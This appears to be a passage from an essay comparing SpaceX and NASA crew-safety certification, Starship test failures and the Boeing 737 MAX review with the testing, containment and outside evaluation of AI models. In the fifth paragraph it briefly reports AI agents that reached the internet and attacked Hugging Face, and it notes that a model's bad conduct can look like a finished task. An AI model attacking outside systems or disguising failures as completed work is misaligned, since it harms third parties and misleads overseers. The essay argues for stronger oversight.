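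SpaceX itself moved much more slowly when people would be aboard. NASA chose the company in 2014 to carry astronauts in its Crew Dragon capsule and hoped for flights by 2017, but the first astronauts flew in May 2020. Before that, SpaceX had to complete an uncrewed trip to the International Space Station and show that the capsule could escape from a failing rocket.

SpaceX's capsule completed its uncrewed trip successfully in March 2019. The following month, it exploded on the ground during a test of its escape engines. Investigators concluded that a leaking component had let propellant into the wrong part of the system. SpaceX redesigned the escape system and tested it in flight in January 2020. If NASA had accepted the successful trip as sufficient evidence of safety, it might have put astronauts in a capsule with that fault.

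NASA also wanted the estimated chance of losing a crew to be no higher than one in 270. By the rule of three, SpaceX would have needed about 810 flights without a loss to demonstrate this from flights alone, so NASA had to rely heavily on tests of individual parts and on engineering analysis. Developers who want to show that an AI model will almost never cause a catastrophe face the same problem, but they understand how a model works internally much less well than engineers understand a valve.

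A long review does not guarantee a good decision. In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner, a capsule developed under the same programme. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. NASA sent it back empty and brought the astronauts home in a Crew Dragon nine months after launch.

### What made failure affordable

Starship's early explosions killed nobody because the vehicles carried no crew. A developer can likewise test an AI model on invented data and simulated networks before anyone relies on it. But the developer's staff begin to rely on the model during internal deployment, and a wider release exposes customers to its faults. Releasing a model to a small group is therefore closer to a flight with a few passengers than to an uncrewed test.

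SpaceX also flies from the coast, and officials close nearby roads, waters and airspace before a launch, but these precautions don't prevent all damage. Starship's first full launch, in April 2023, wrecked the launch pad and threw concrete over the surrounding area. In January 2025 another Starship broke up in flight, and debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands while airliners changed course to avoid it. Engineers can at least calculate roughly how far the pieces of a rocket could travel. They can't do this for an AI agent that reaches the internet, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. The best substitute for a cleared area is an isolated computer system, which protects people only while it stays isolated. Unlike a rocket that has exploded, a dangerous model can also continue to spread, because anyone who steals it can copy it.

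A lost prototype provides useful evidence if it was well measured. SpaceX fills its vehicles with sensors and cameras, so it usually learns much more from a crash than NASA could from the loss of Mars Polar Lander. AI developers have some advantages because they can record everything a model writes and does, and run the same version again under slightly different conditions. But a model's bad conduct can be harder to notice than a rocket explosion, because it can look like a finished task.

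SpaceX learned quickly by building and flying prototypes, but it needed separate approval from NASA before it could carry the agency's astronauts. NASA required evidence before it would trust the company with a crew, and no number of uncrewed flights could replace its approval. NASA was under pressure to approve because it was paying Russia to take astronauts to the International Space Station in the meantime. However, it could refuse without giving up its main source of income, whereas an AI company that reviews its own model before release has more to lose by refusing.

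An outside check can become weak if the people who run it depend on the developer. The FAA let some Boeing employees act on its behalf during the certification of the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test pilot's 10-second response, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Outside evaluators who work within AI companies would be in a stronger position if they had a right to see unfavourable internal results and could report them without the company's permission.
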